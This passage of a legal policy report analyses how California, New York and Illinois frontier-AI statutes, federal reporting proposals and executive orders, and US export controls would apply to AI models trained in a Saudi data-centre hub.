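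If the Saudi company sells chatbot subscriptions to Californians, California has a clear local interest in a transparency report for the model they use. There is much less reason to think the legislature wanted to regulate how the company secures a separate model that it keeps in Riyadh and has never offered in America. A court could apply SB 53 to the first model but not the second.

Illinois courts use a stricter version of the presumption. In *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), the Illinois Supreme Court looked for clear intent in a statute's express provisions and limited the state's consumer fraud law to transactions that took place "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. SB 315 does not expressly mention training abroad. The state could point out that the legislature limited the disclosure statement, but not the other duties, to activity in Illinois. But silence is weak evidence of the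 clear intent that *Avery* requires, so a Saudi company with a few customers in Chicago would have a good defence against the audit requirement.

### Can a state court hear the case?

Even if a statute covers the company, the state's courts also need personal jurisdiction, meaning authority over the defendant. California's courts have it over the San Francisco company. Under *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), a corporation is normally "at home" where it is incorporated and where it has its principal place of business, and courts there can hear claims about its conduct anywhere in the world. California's attorney general could therefore sue over the Riyadh run even if nobody in California had ever used the model.

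The Saudi company is not at home in California, so the attorney general would have to show that it had deliberately done business in the state and that the case arose from or related to that business. Selling subscriptions to Californians should satisfy the first requirement. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the federal appeals court that covers California allowed a Californian to sue a Canadian e-commerce company in California over data taken from his device, even though the company had not singled out the state.

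Whether the second requirement is met depends on the duty in dispute. A missing transparency report for the chatbot relates directly to the company's Californian sales, but a security failure affecting the unreleased model does not, unless the company is training that model as the chatbot's next version. In *Ford v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the Supreme Court allowed two states to hear claims over cars that Ford had first sold elsewhere, because Ford served a market for the same models in those states. But the accidents in that case had injured people in those states, whereas the security failure would have harmed nobody in California.

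California might win a suit and still collect no money, because courts in one country generally do not enforce another country's public penalties. It would need to find assets or payments in the United States. The European Commission can remove a non-compliant model from the EU market, but SB 53 gives California no comparable power. A Saudi company with no American bank account could lose in court and keep selling, at least until its payment processor or app store intervened.

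### The Commerce Clause after *National Pork Producers v. Ross*

The US Constitution gives Congress power over interstate and foreign commerce. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against commerce from elsewhere or burden it excessively, even when Congress has not legislated. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

Before 2023, companies often argued that the dormant Commerce Clause barred almost any state law that in practice controlled conduct outside the state. The pork industry used this argument against a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures. California imports nearly all its pork, so the law in effect made farmers elsewhere rebuild their barns. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, all nine justices rejected a near-automatic rule against such effects. The industry also lost, by five votes to four,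 on its claim that the law burdened interstate commerce too heavily. The balancing test behind that claim survives, because six justices accepted that courts may weigh a law's burdens against its local benefits in some cases.

*Ross* makes the San Francisco company's constitutional challenge difficult. SB 53 treats Californian and outside developers alike, and it requires documents and reports but does not dictate how or where they train. Writing a framework is a small burden compared with the cost of the training run, and the state has an obvious interest in preventing mass casualties. Some lawyers give *Ross* less weight. Frazier, in testimony published by the House Judiciary Committee, called it a "false impression" that muddled Commerce Clause rulings had relaxed the limits on states. a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* argues that states should regulate harmful uses of AI within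 their borders, such as fraud. a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in keeping state law away from model development.

The critics' strongest point is that SB 53 lacks a condition found in the pork law at issue in *Ross*. That law applied only to pork sold in California, so a farmer could avoid it by selling elsewhere. As long as a Saudi company has Californian customers, the state can apply SB 53 as if it had the same condition. If the company has no connection with California, the literal text directly regulates foreign conduct, and *Ross* left room to strike that down. A court would probably read SB 53 narrowly to avoid the problem. MultiState thinks New York's scope clause could help protect the RAISE Act from this kind of challenge, and by the same reasoning California would probably be wise to add one.

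Courts also scrutinize state laws that affect foreign commerce somewhat more closely than those that affect commerce between the states. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the Supreme Court stopped California localities from taxing Japanese shipping containers, partly because the tax could prevent the federal government from speaking with one voice. But in *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), the Court let California consider a multinational's worldwide income when calculating its state tax. SB 53 similarly uses worldwide revenue to decide which developers are "large". That use would probably survive a challenge, but *Ross* did not involve foreign commerce, so a Saudi company could ask the courts for a stricter test.

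### Would a hub under US law bring state law with it?

If the United States became the guest state of an Extended Hub outside Riyadh, Saudi Arabia would have agreed to admit "US law". But much American contract, property and tort law comes from individual states, so someone would have to decide which state's law, if any, applied in the hub.

Congress solved a similar problem with the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act of 1953, which applies federal law to oil platforms in federal waters and fills the gaps with the adjacent state's law where the two are consistent. Riyadh has no adjacent American state, and US embassies are not part of any state either. An agreement could name California law, or Delaware law because so many American companies are incorporated there. Unless Congress or the two governments make some such choice, there is no good reason to think that SB 53 would automatically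 apply in a hub.

If the agreement chose California law in full, SB 53 could reach developers it would otherwise miss. A Singaporean company with no customers or staff in California might become subject to it by renting machines in the hub. But incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and only California's attorney general can seek the penalties. The agreement would have to assign those duties to federal officials or leave California to enforce its law in a hub it had not negotiated. The RAISE Act would be even harder to apply through the agreement, because a building in Riyadh is not "in New York State" even if New York law governs it.

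A Virtual Hub raises a smaller version of the same question, because the designated law depends on where the customer is domiciled or incorporated. If the San Francisco company is incorporated in Delaware, the provider might designate US law and, at the state level, Delaware law. Delaware has not enacted a frontier statute like those in California, New York and Illinois.

None of this would free the San Francisco company from SB 53. The company's duties come from its status as a developer and its presence in California, so they apply whether or not the hub adopts California law. A Saudi promise to apply Singaporean or Delaware law inside the hub does not bind California.

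A federal agreement could be a greater obstacle. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers doing business in the state to disclose policies they or related companies had sold in Europe before and during the Second World War. The law conflicted with the president's policy of settling Holocaust-era claims through agreements with European governments. It required disclosure about foreign conduct, as SB 53 does in part. If a US–Saudi agreement provided that only federal officials would supervise the hub, or that certain information about it would stay secret, a developer could use *Garamendi* to resist California's requirements. SB 53 allows redactions for national security, which reduces the risk of conflict but does not remove it.

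### Court challenges and federal opposition

No company or federal agency seems to have sued to block SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. The closest case concerns a different California law, which requires AI companies to disclose information about their training data. xAI asked a federal court to suspend that law, but the court refused. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California has urged the appeals court to uphold the decision, arguing that transparency serves an important governmental interest. The outcome could affect SB 53, since both laws make developers publish information they might prefer to keep private.

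The federal government has been more openly hostile, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes it as actively opposing state attempts to regulate frontier AI. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation in December 2025, shortly before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act. The order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, including on Commerce Clause grounds. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and the task force would still have to win in court.

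The order did not stop the states from legislating. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported in June that Congress had stalled while state legislatures pressed ahead. Illinois enacted its law the following month. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three statutes as an apparently coordinated set that moves American regulation closer to the EU's AI Act. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will offer them in all three states.

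Congress could still displace that standard. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a proposed three-year ban on state laws targeting model development. SB 53 already does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, so a San Francisco company training a model in Riyadh for the Pentagon might be free of some California duties that would apply to the same run for a commercial customer. California may also let developers follow an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own, and New York and Illinois have similar provisions.

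## US federal reporting duties: nationality as the trigger

The size of the Riyadh run does not currently trigger any federal duty for the San Francisco company to report it to Washington, although US export rules on the chips may apply. The Biden administration began creating a reporting duty that would have covered American developers even when they trained models abroad, but President Trump ended that work in January 2025. Congress is now considering bills that would regulate large developers, but none of the published texts uses nationality to decide which developers are covered.

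### The 2023 order and the 2024 proposal

Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly capable models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report it and its location.

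A president generally needs a statute to impose duties like these on private companies, and the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information to assess whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department argued in the Federal Register that military suppliers would need these models, so the government had to know who was building them and how safe and secure they were. This helps to explain why the duty depended on nationality, since a model that an American company trains in Riyadh can end up in American military equipment as easily as one it trains in Texas.

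The department first used the power on 26 January 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers. In September it proposed a rule that would have required regular reports. A company would have had to notify the department if it conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquired a cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second (just over 40,000 GB300 chips in 16-bit arithmetic).

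The proposal defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning, but unlike the EU guidelines and SB 53, it did not tell developers to add up the compute from separate stages. A developer that trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations in Riyadh and the same number in Texas could have argued that it had conducted two runs, each under the threshold. The department would presumably have replied that training one model is one process, and it could have settled the point in a final rule.

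Notices would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October, each covering the developer's plans for the next six months. This schedule suited projects that take a year to plan better than runs arranged at short notice on rented chips. If the San Francisco company decided in June to start training on 1 September, it would have had to notify the department by 15 July, about seven weeks ahead. But if it decided in late July to start on 1 August, its two-month run would have ended before the next notice was due on 15 October.

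After receiving a notice, the department would have sent the company questions on at least four topics:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected the training process from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were secured
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done about them
- anything else relevant to the model's safety or to national security

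The company would have had 30 days to answer, and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. The answers would have been confidential. The law firm Steptoe (2024) pointed out that the department could only have collected information, not ordered the company to change anything. The Riyadh run could therefore have continued while the company prepared its answers.

### Who was a "covered U.S. person"?

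The duty applied to a "covered U.S. person", defined as a US citizen, a permanent resident, an organisation formed under US law "including foreign branches", or any individual located in the United States.

| Who trains the model or owns the cluster | Would they have had to report? |
|---|---|
| The San Francisco company, through a Riyadh branch | Yes |
| Its Singaporean subsidiary | Probably not, but the parent might |
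| A Saudi company with American engineers | Not the company; the engineers only on a very literal reading |
| A Saudi company with a research office in California | Probably not the company |
| An American cloud company that rents its cluster to a Saudi developer | Yes, for a large enough cluster, but not for the run |

The San Francisco company would still have had to report a run by its Riyadh branch even if an agreement had applied Singaporean law inside the hub.

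The definition did not mention subsidiaries, so Steptoe concluded that the rule did not cover them, which is probably right. When the US government wants to regulate foreign subsidiaries, it usually says so. The Cuban embargo rules, for example, expressly cover foreign companies that Americans own or control.

But a subsidiary that existed only on paper might not have been enough. If engineers in San Francisco designed the run, started the jobs remotely and received the weights, the parent would have had trouble denying that it was conducting the run. To avoid reporting, the developer would probably have needed a subsidiary with its own staff and real control over the training. In a Virtual Hub, by contrast, a newly incorporated subsidiary may be able to change the governing law just by signing the contract.

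The definition included individual citizens wherever they lived, so an American engineer who launched a training run for a Saudi company in Riyadh might have "conducted" it. That engineer would then have had to email the Commerce Department every quarter and answer questions about the employer's weights and safety tests, probably in breach of contract. The department probably did not intend this. It estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time and that compliance would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. Neither estimate makes much sense if every American on a training team has to file. A sensible final rule would have said that employees do not conduct their employer's run.

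It was also unclear whether the rule covered foreign companies with offices in the United States. Steptoe described it as covering "entities located within the United States", but the proposed text referred only to a "person (individual)" located there. Under that wording, the rule covered a Saudi company's researchers in California but not the company itself, unless it had set up an American subsidiary to employ them.

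The department could have learned about some foreign runs indirectly, through the rule on clusters. An American cloud company that owned 50,000 GB300s outside Riyadh would have had to report them even if all its customers were Saudi. The department would have known that the cluster existed and could have asked what it was for, though the cloud company might not have known what its customers were training.

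### What remained after January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule before or since, and a proposed rule is not binding. The January 2024 survey therefore seems to be the only time the government applied the reporting duty. The answers were confidential, so there is no public record of whether any company reported training abroad.

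A future president could revive the duty fairly quickly if Congress keeps the relevant part of the Defense Production Act in force. The department would not need to wait for a rule, since it sent its first survey almost eight months before proposing one. It could also cover subsidiaries by asking American parents about large runs at any company they control. This would only require parents to hand over information they already have, which is easier to justify than regulating a Singaporean company directly.

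### The June 2026 order

Trump's order on frontier models, signed on 2 June 2026, takes a voluntary approach. It directs national security and other officials to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to decide which are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, an earlier version had a 90-day window, and the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns about American competitiveness.

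The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, the government cannot veto a launch, and developers still decide when to release.

The training location does not seem to matter under this order. Neither law firm mentions a location requirement, and the threshold depends on what the model can do. The San Francisco company could offer its Riyadh model for review on the same terms as one trained in Texas, or decline to offer either. A Saudi developer might also be able to take part, since both firms refer simply to AI developers. However, American intelligence officials may be reluctant to share the results of classified tests with a Saudi company.

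Under the order, the federal government learns much less about offshore training than it would have under the 2024 proposal. It sees a model only if the developer volunteers it, and only when the developer is preparing to release it, which could be months after the training run ended. WilmerHale expects that parts of the framework may end up in government contracts and procurement standards. If that happens, companies that want federal customers may have little choice about taking part, and a contract could require them to disclose where a model was trained, which the order does not.

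### Bills that would cover developers again

Two days after Trump signed the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would cover an entity that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year. Its definitions include no test of nationality or location. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) finds that most of the duties closely follow the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue would also have to hire a federally licensed auditor every six months.

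In July the same sponsors introduced a narrower bill on frontier models. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes it as part of the same framework. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is more useful for judging offshore runs because it gives more detail on a developer's connection with the United States. The developer must be "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and someone must make the model available or use it in that commerce.

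These conditions would solve a problem that SB 53 leaves to the courts. The Saudi company that sells a chatbot to Californians operates in American foreign commerce, but a separate model it keeps in Riyadh does not enter that commerce, so the bill would probably cover only the chatbot's model. If an engineer in California tests the San Francisco company's Riyadh model over the internet, the engineer has probably used it in foreign commerce. Until someone does so, the company could argue that the half-trained model is not covered.

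The bill would attach duties to several stages:

- **Training.** A large developer could not develop a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement would list the company's offices in the United States but not its foreign data centres. A large developer is one that, with its affiliates, has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.
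- **Internal use.** Large developers would normally report every three months on catastrophic risks from using their own models.
- **Release.** All frontier developers would publish a transparency report, as under SB 53.
- **Incidents.** Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Theft of weights from the Riyadh hub would count even if nobody was hurt, unlike in California.

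The spending test would include some companies that state laws treat as small. A start-up with $60 million in sales and $2 billion in training costs would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but not under SB 53.

The definition of "affiliate" in both House texts may not cover a corporate structure that offshore developers use. It defines an affiliate as a company that controls another "through an intermediary", is controlled that way, or shares a controller that way. Read literally, this leaves out a Singaporean subsidiary that its American parent owns directly. A court would probably reject such a narrow reading, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary".

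### Could Washington stop a run in Riyadh?

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, internal use or release if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The 2024 proposal gave no US official this power. A provisional order could last 45 days, three-quarters of the two-month booking in Riyadh. A final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on new findings.

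An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped them continue. It would also normally apply to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so the developer could not evade it by distilling the model into a new one. Each day of violation could cost up to $10 million. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the Riyadh cluster rents for about $2.5 million a day, so ignoring an order would cost far more than leaving the chips idle. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

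Whether these powers apply to training abroad would depend on how the courts read the Act. Like state courts, federal courts presume that a statute applies only at home unless it clearly indicates otherwise, and a general reference to foreign commerce is not enough. In the leading example, *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Company* (1991), an American citizen who had worked in Saudi Arabia for an American oil company sued for discrimination. The Supreme Court held that federal employment discrimination law did not protect him, even though the statute covered commerce between a US state and "any place outside thereof". Congress amended the law that same year to protect American citizens working abroad for American companies or foreign companies they control.

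On that precedent, the phrase "interstate or foreign commerce" would not clearly extend the FRONTIER Act to a training run in Riyadh. Most of the duties could still apply, because the San Francisco company would publish its framework and send its reports from California. A suspension order is harder to defend as purely domestic regulation, because its whole purpose would be to stop work in a Saudi data centre. The government could answer that the company would comply by cancelling the job from San Francisco, and that the model's risks extend to the United States. That argument seems reasonable against an American developer but is much weaker against the Saudi operator, even though the bill's wording would bind an operator that knew about the order and kept the machines running.

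If Congress wants the Act to cover offshore training runs, it could say so explicitly, following its own example from 1991. One sentence could cover models trained anywhere in the world by American companies or foreign companies they control. That would restore nationality as a trigger and close the subsidiary gap in the 2024 proposal.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate Senate bill to make developers design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The senators had not published a text by mid-September, so it is not publicly known whether the bill would cover training abroad. A power over releases would at least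 leave less room for dispute about foreign training, because a release to American users takes place in the United States.

| Proposal | Who is covered | When it would apply | Would training abroad count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Developers above 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue | From training to release | Probably for American companies, but the definitions are silent |
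| FRONTIER Act (July) | Developers above 10^26 operations with a link to US commerce | Training, internal use and release | Probably for reporting; doubtful for some suspension orders |
| Senate draft (September) | Makers of the most advanced models | Design and release | Unknown |

### Preemption could leave a gap

All three proposals would also displace some state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. An accompanying document from Trahan's office lists the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois among those affected. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current minimum into a maximum.

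The FRONTIER Act has no three-year limit, but it covers fewer subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on these subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the three state laws, though the word "new" might suggest that existing laws are safe. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since they are not among the subjects covered.

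For an American developer training in Riyadh, this would mostly replace three sets of duties with one. It would also avoid doubts about whether states can constitutionally regulate foreign conduct.

The bill could leave some training outside both federal and state rules because its ban on state rules is broader than the federal duties it creates. The ban would protect anyone who trains or owns an AI model, but the duties would apply only to frontier developers with a link to American commerce. If a court held that the duties did not cover part of a training run in Riyadh, California could not apply SB 53 to that part. Congress could avoid this by limiting preemption to the developers and conduct that the federal Act regulates.

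None of these bills appears close to passage. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported the same month that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. An earlier attempt at preemption also failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

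## US export controls: jurisdiction that follows the chips

The San Francisco company does not have to report its Riyadh training run to the US government, but the government helped decide whether the cluster could be built. Nobody may ship chips as powerful as Nvidia's GB300 to Saudi Arabia without a US export licence, and the chips remain subject to US rules after they arrive.

### How the regulations apply inside a hub

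The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology with a link to the United States. American-made items are subject to the regulations anywhere in the world. Foreign-made items can also be subject to them if they contain enough controlled American parts or, under the foreign direct product rule, if the manufacturer used certain American technology. The foreign direct product rule matters for Nvidia because a Taiwanese company manufactures its processors. A server shipped directly from Taiwan to Riyadh can therefore still need a US export license.

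The regulations cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A transfer can be a change in who uses an item or what they use it for. If the Saudi company Humain sold some of its chips to the Singaporean government for a Private Hub next door, the sale could still need a new licence.

Saudi Arabia can agree that Singaporean law governs everything in the hub, but it cannot waive conditions the United States imposed. An exporter might instead argue that the hub changes the chips' destination. A GB300 bound for France normally needs no licence, so if France had an Extended Hub outside Riyadh, the exporter might claim that a GB300 sent there needs none either.

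Applying foreign law inside a Saudi data center would almost certainly not change how US licensing rules treat it. The rules classify Saudi Arabia as a destination regardless of which law governs a particular building, and the Saudi draft preserves Saudi sovereignty. The rules are also meant to stop chips from reaching the wrong users, and that risk depends on where the chips physically are.

### Licences for the destination and the buyer

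BIS sorts countries into groups. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restores licence requirements for advanced chips going to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Saudi Arabia has long been in D:4, which concerns missile technology. The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there will divert chips.

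In those five countries, buyers with a US headquarters or parent do not need a licence if the exporter reports the transaction. Morrison Foerster mentions no similar exclusion for the D groups. Therefore, the San Francisco company could probably send GB300s to its own data centre in Singapore without a licence, but not to one near Riyadh.

A separate requirement depends on who owns the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on 31 May 2026, confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. If the Paris subsidiary of a Hangzhou company orders GB300s, the exporter needs a licence even though the chips are going to France. The requirement dates from November 2023, but some exporters had wondered whether BIS still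 enforced it. Crowell & Moring advises exporters to check who ultimately owns their customers, wherever those customers operate.

The May guidance did not cover all Chinese use of American chips abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly rented machines in Southeast Asia from non-Chinese owners, so the buyers of the chips had no Chinese parent company. BIS also allowed legitimate data-centre operators to keep using the chips they already had.

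### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The November rule closes most of this gap. It requires a licence when the person shipping or transferring advanced chips knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are based in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate owner is. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", whether in a single data centre or across linked ones.

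A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For a GB300 in 16-bit arithmetic, that is 2,500 × 16 = 40,000, so the threshold is about 300 chips. The regulations use whichever number format gives the highest score, which probably brings the threshold closer to 200 chips. Even 300 chips at 40% utilisation would need more than a year to reach 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26. A Chinese developer that stayed under the threshold could fine-tune models but could not realistically train a frontier model from scratch.

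BIS states this aim in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which says the restrictions will make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. The bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

The November rule avoids an old legal difficulty by regulating how chips are used. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill pending in June, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given BIS authority over remote access. Under the November rule, if a Saudi operator starts renting enough of its chips to Chinese customers, that change of use can itself require a licence, even if the operator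 took no part in the original export.

A Hangzhou company could set up a Singaporean subsidiary, rent 5,000 chips in a Virtual Hub and have Singaporean law govern its training data. This structure would work under the Saudi draft, but the operator would still need a US licence because the customer's ultimate parent would be Chinese.

Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable", so some operators may dispute whether they ever needed a licence.

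### Weapons, military intelligence and diverted chips

Another set of controls depends on what the trained model is for. Part 744 of the regulations restricts exports that would support weapons of mass destruction, or military intelligence in China, Russia and certain other countries. BIS explained in a policy statement of 13 May 2025 that an exporter may need a licence if it knows that a foreign cloud company will use its chips to train a model for one of these purposes for a customer based in a D:5 country or Macau. The statement also covered operators that used chips they already owned for such training, and Americans who helped them.

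According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS warned that it could add companies to the Entity List, its export blacklist, even without an export violation. A Saudi operator that never breaks a licence condition could therefore still lose its supply of American chips.

Knowledge is difficult to prove. A general-purpose model can summarise both hospital records and satellite reports, and during pre-training there may be no evidence that a military agency will later use it. The November rule reduces this problem for Chinese customers, because the amount of computing power they rent is now enough on its own to require a licence. For Saudi or American customers, the model's purpose still matters.

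General Prohibition 10 applies to people who deal with chips after someone has broken the rules. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes it as a ban on acts related to a controlled item by anyone who knows of a past, present or future violation. Knowledge includes awareness that a violation is highly probable. Using the item is one of the prohibited acts, so a training run on smuggled chips can itself be a violation. If the San Francisco company learned three weeks into its run that a reseller had used false documents to obtain the Riyadh chips, it could not safely finish the run and treat the violation as the reseller's alone.

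Switching to Chinese hardware does not necessarily avoid US export controls. In May 2025, BIS warned that Huawei's Ascend processors had probably been made in violation of US export rules, so using them anywhere could breach General Prohibition 10. Huawei and a Saudi operator could dispute that view, but an American developer would take a serious legal risk by training on Ascend chips in a hub.

### The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights

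For about 22 months, the regulations also controlled models themselves. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, required licences for advanced chips worldwide, although Freifeld (2026) reports that it exempted close allies from most restrictions. The rule also created a category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers could still publish their weights, because the regulations do not control published technology.

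The rule extended to some weights produced abroad with controlled American chips. If a Saudi company with no business in America had trained a closed model on the Riyadh cluster, the model would have passed 10^26 operations on day 33. The company could then have needed Washington's permission to send the weights to a customer in Brazil. The chips would have given the United States authority over the model as well as the data centre. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the congressional watchdog, notes that companies also had to treat some training of these models as a warning sign and check whether the resulting weights could go to their intended destination.

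BIS never enforced any of this. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Commerce did not repeal the rule, which stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. A year later, GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect and that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. In July 2026, according to Morgan Lewis, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the rule.

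The November rule removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including category 4E091. In theory, a company that exported controlled weights without a licence between May 2025 and November 2026 broke a regulation that was in force. But a later administration would find it very hard to punish the company, because officials had publicly said they would not apply the Diffusion Rule.

BIS had meanwhile restricted models another way, by private notice. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had often used such letters for semiconductor sales to China, but never so broadly for AI models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans quickly enough,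 so it disabled the models for everyone. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the department withdrew the controls on 30 June.

Mayer Brown questions the letter's legal basis, partly because the letter treated API access as a controlled release, contrary to the older BIS opinions. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada also sued. But Kessler defended the power at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he warned that the bureau can restrict a model's spread if its developer does not follow the voluntary review process in President Trump's June order.

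Such a letter would be harder to use against a model that the San Francisco company had trained and kept in Riyadh. The weights would never have been exported from the United States, and with category 4E091 gone, the use of American chips no longer clearly makes them subject to the regulations. BIS could argue that the model contains American technology because engineers in San Francisco designed it, and China's commerce ministry might argue something similar about a model designed in Hangzhou. The company would probably comply while contesting the point, since it would need BIS's approval for its next shipment of chips to Riyadh.

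### The UAE's approved list

The United States now treats the United Arab Emirates more favourably than Saudi Arabia. The BIS rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) moved the country from group D:4 to A:5, which contains many close US partners. The rule took effect on 10 July. Advanced chips still need a licence unless the company receiving them and all end users are on an approved list.

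The list covers Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors. It also covers eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The only other companies on it are the Emirati company G42 and its affiliate Core42, whose approval expires on 6 April 2027. Other companies may apply, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide.

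| Who receives the GB300s | In Abu Dhabi | Outside Riyadh |
|---|---|---|
| An agency of the host government | No licence | Licence |
| The main local AI company | No licence for G42 until April 2027 | Licence, which Humain has for a limited number |
| Microsoft or OpenAI | No licence | Licence |
| An American developer not on the list | Licence | Licence |
| A subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence | Licence |

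G42 and Core42 can keep their approval without reapplying if they "become U.S. companies" by the deadline. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define that phrase. It could mean incorporating in Delaware, which would be easy, or moving the headquarters or selling control to Americans, which would change the companies much more. BIS calls the listed American firms "U.S.-headquartered", which suggests that incorporating in Delaware would not be enough. Under the list's terms, the approvals also expire automatically unless BIS gives notice, with no exception for a company that has become American. G42 would therefore be wise to get written confirmation from BIS.

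If G42 became a US company, it could also come under rules unrelated to chips. If a future administration revived the 2024 reporting proposal, a Delaware company would have to report its large training runs in Abu Dhabi. Courts in the state where it was incorporated or had its headquarters could hear claims about its conduct worldwide.

The list also affects foreign governments that want zones in the UAE. The UAE has data embassy agreements with France and Italy, but neither government is on the list. If France wanted GB300s for its own data embassy in Abu Dhabi, its supplier would probably need a licence that it would not need to ship them to Paris.

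The rule is less clear about whether everyone who trains on an approved company's machines also needs approval. It requires approval for "all end users", but BIS normally defines an end user as someone who receives and uses the exported item, and a customer who rents computing time never receives a chip. On that reading, the San Francisco company could train on G42's cluster without joining the list, unless G42's terms with BIS prevented it. A Chinese customer would face the November rule, and the approved list does not override the controls on weapons and military intelligence.

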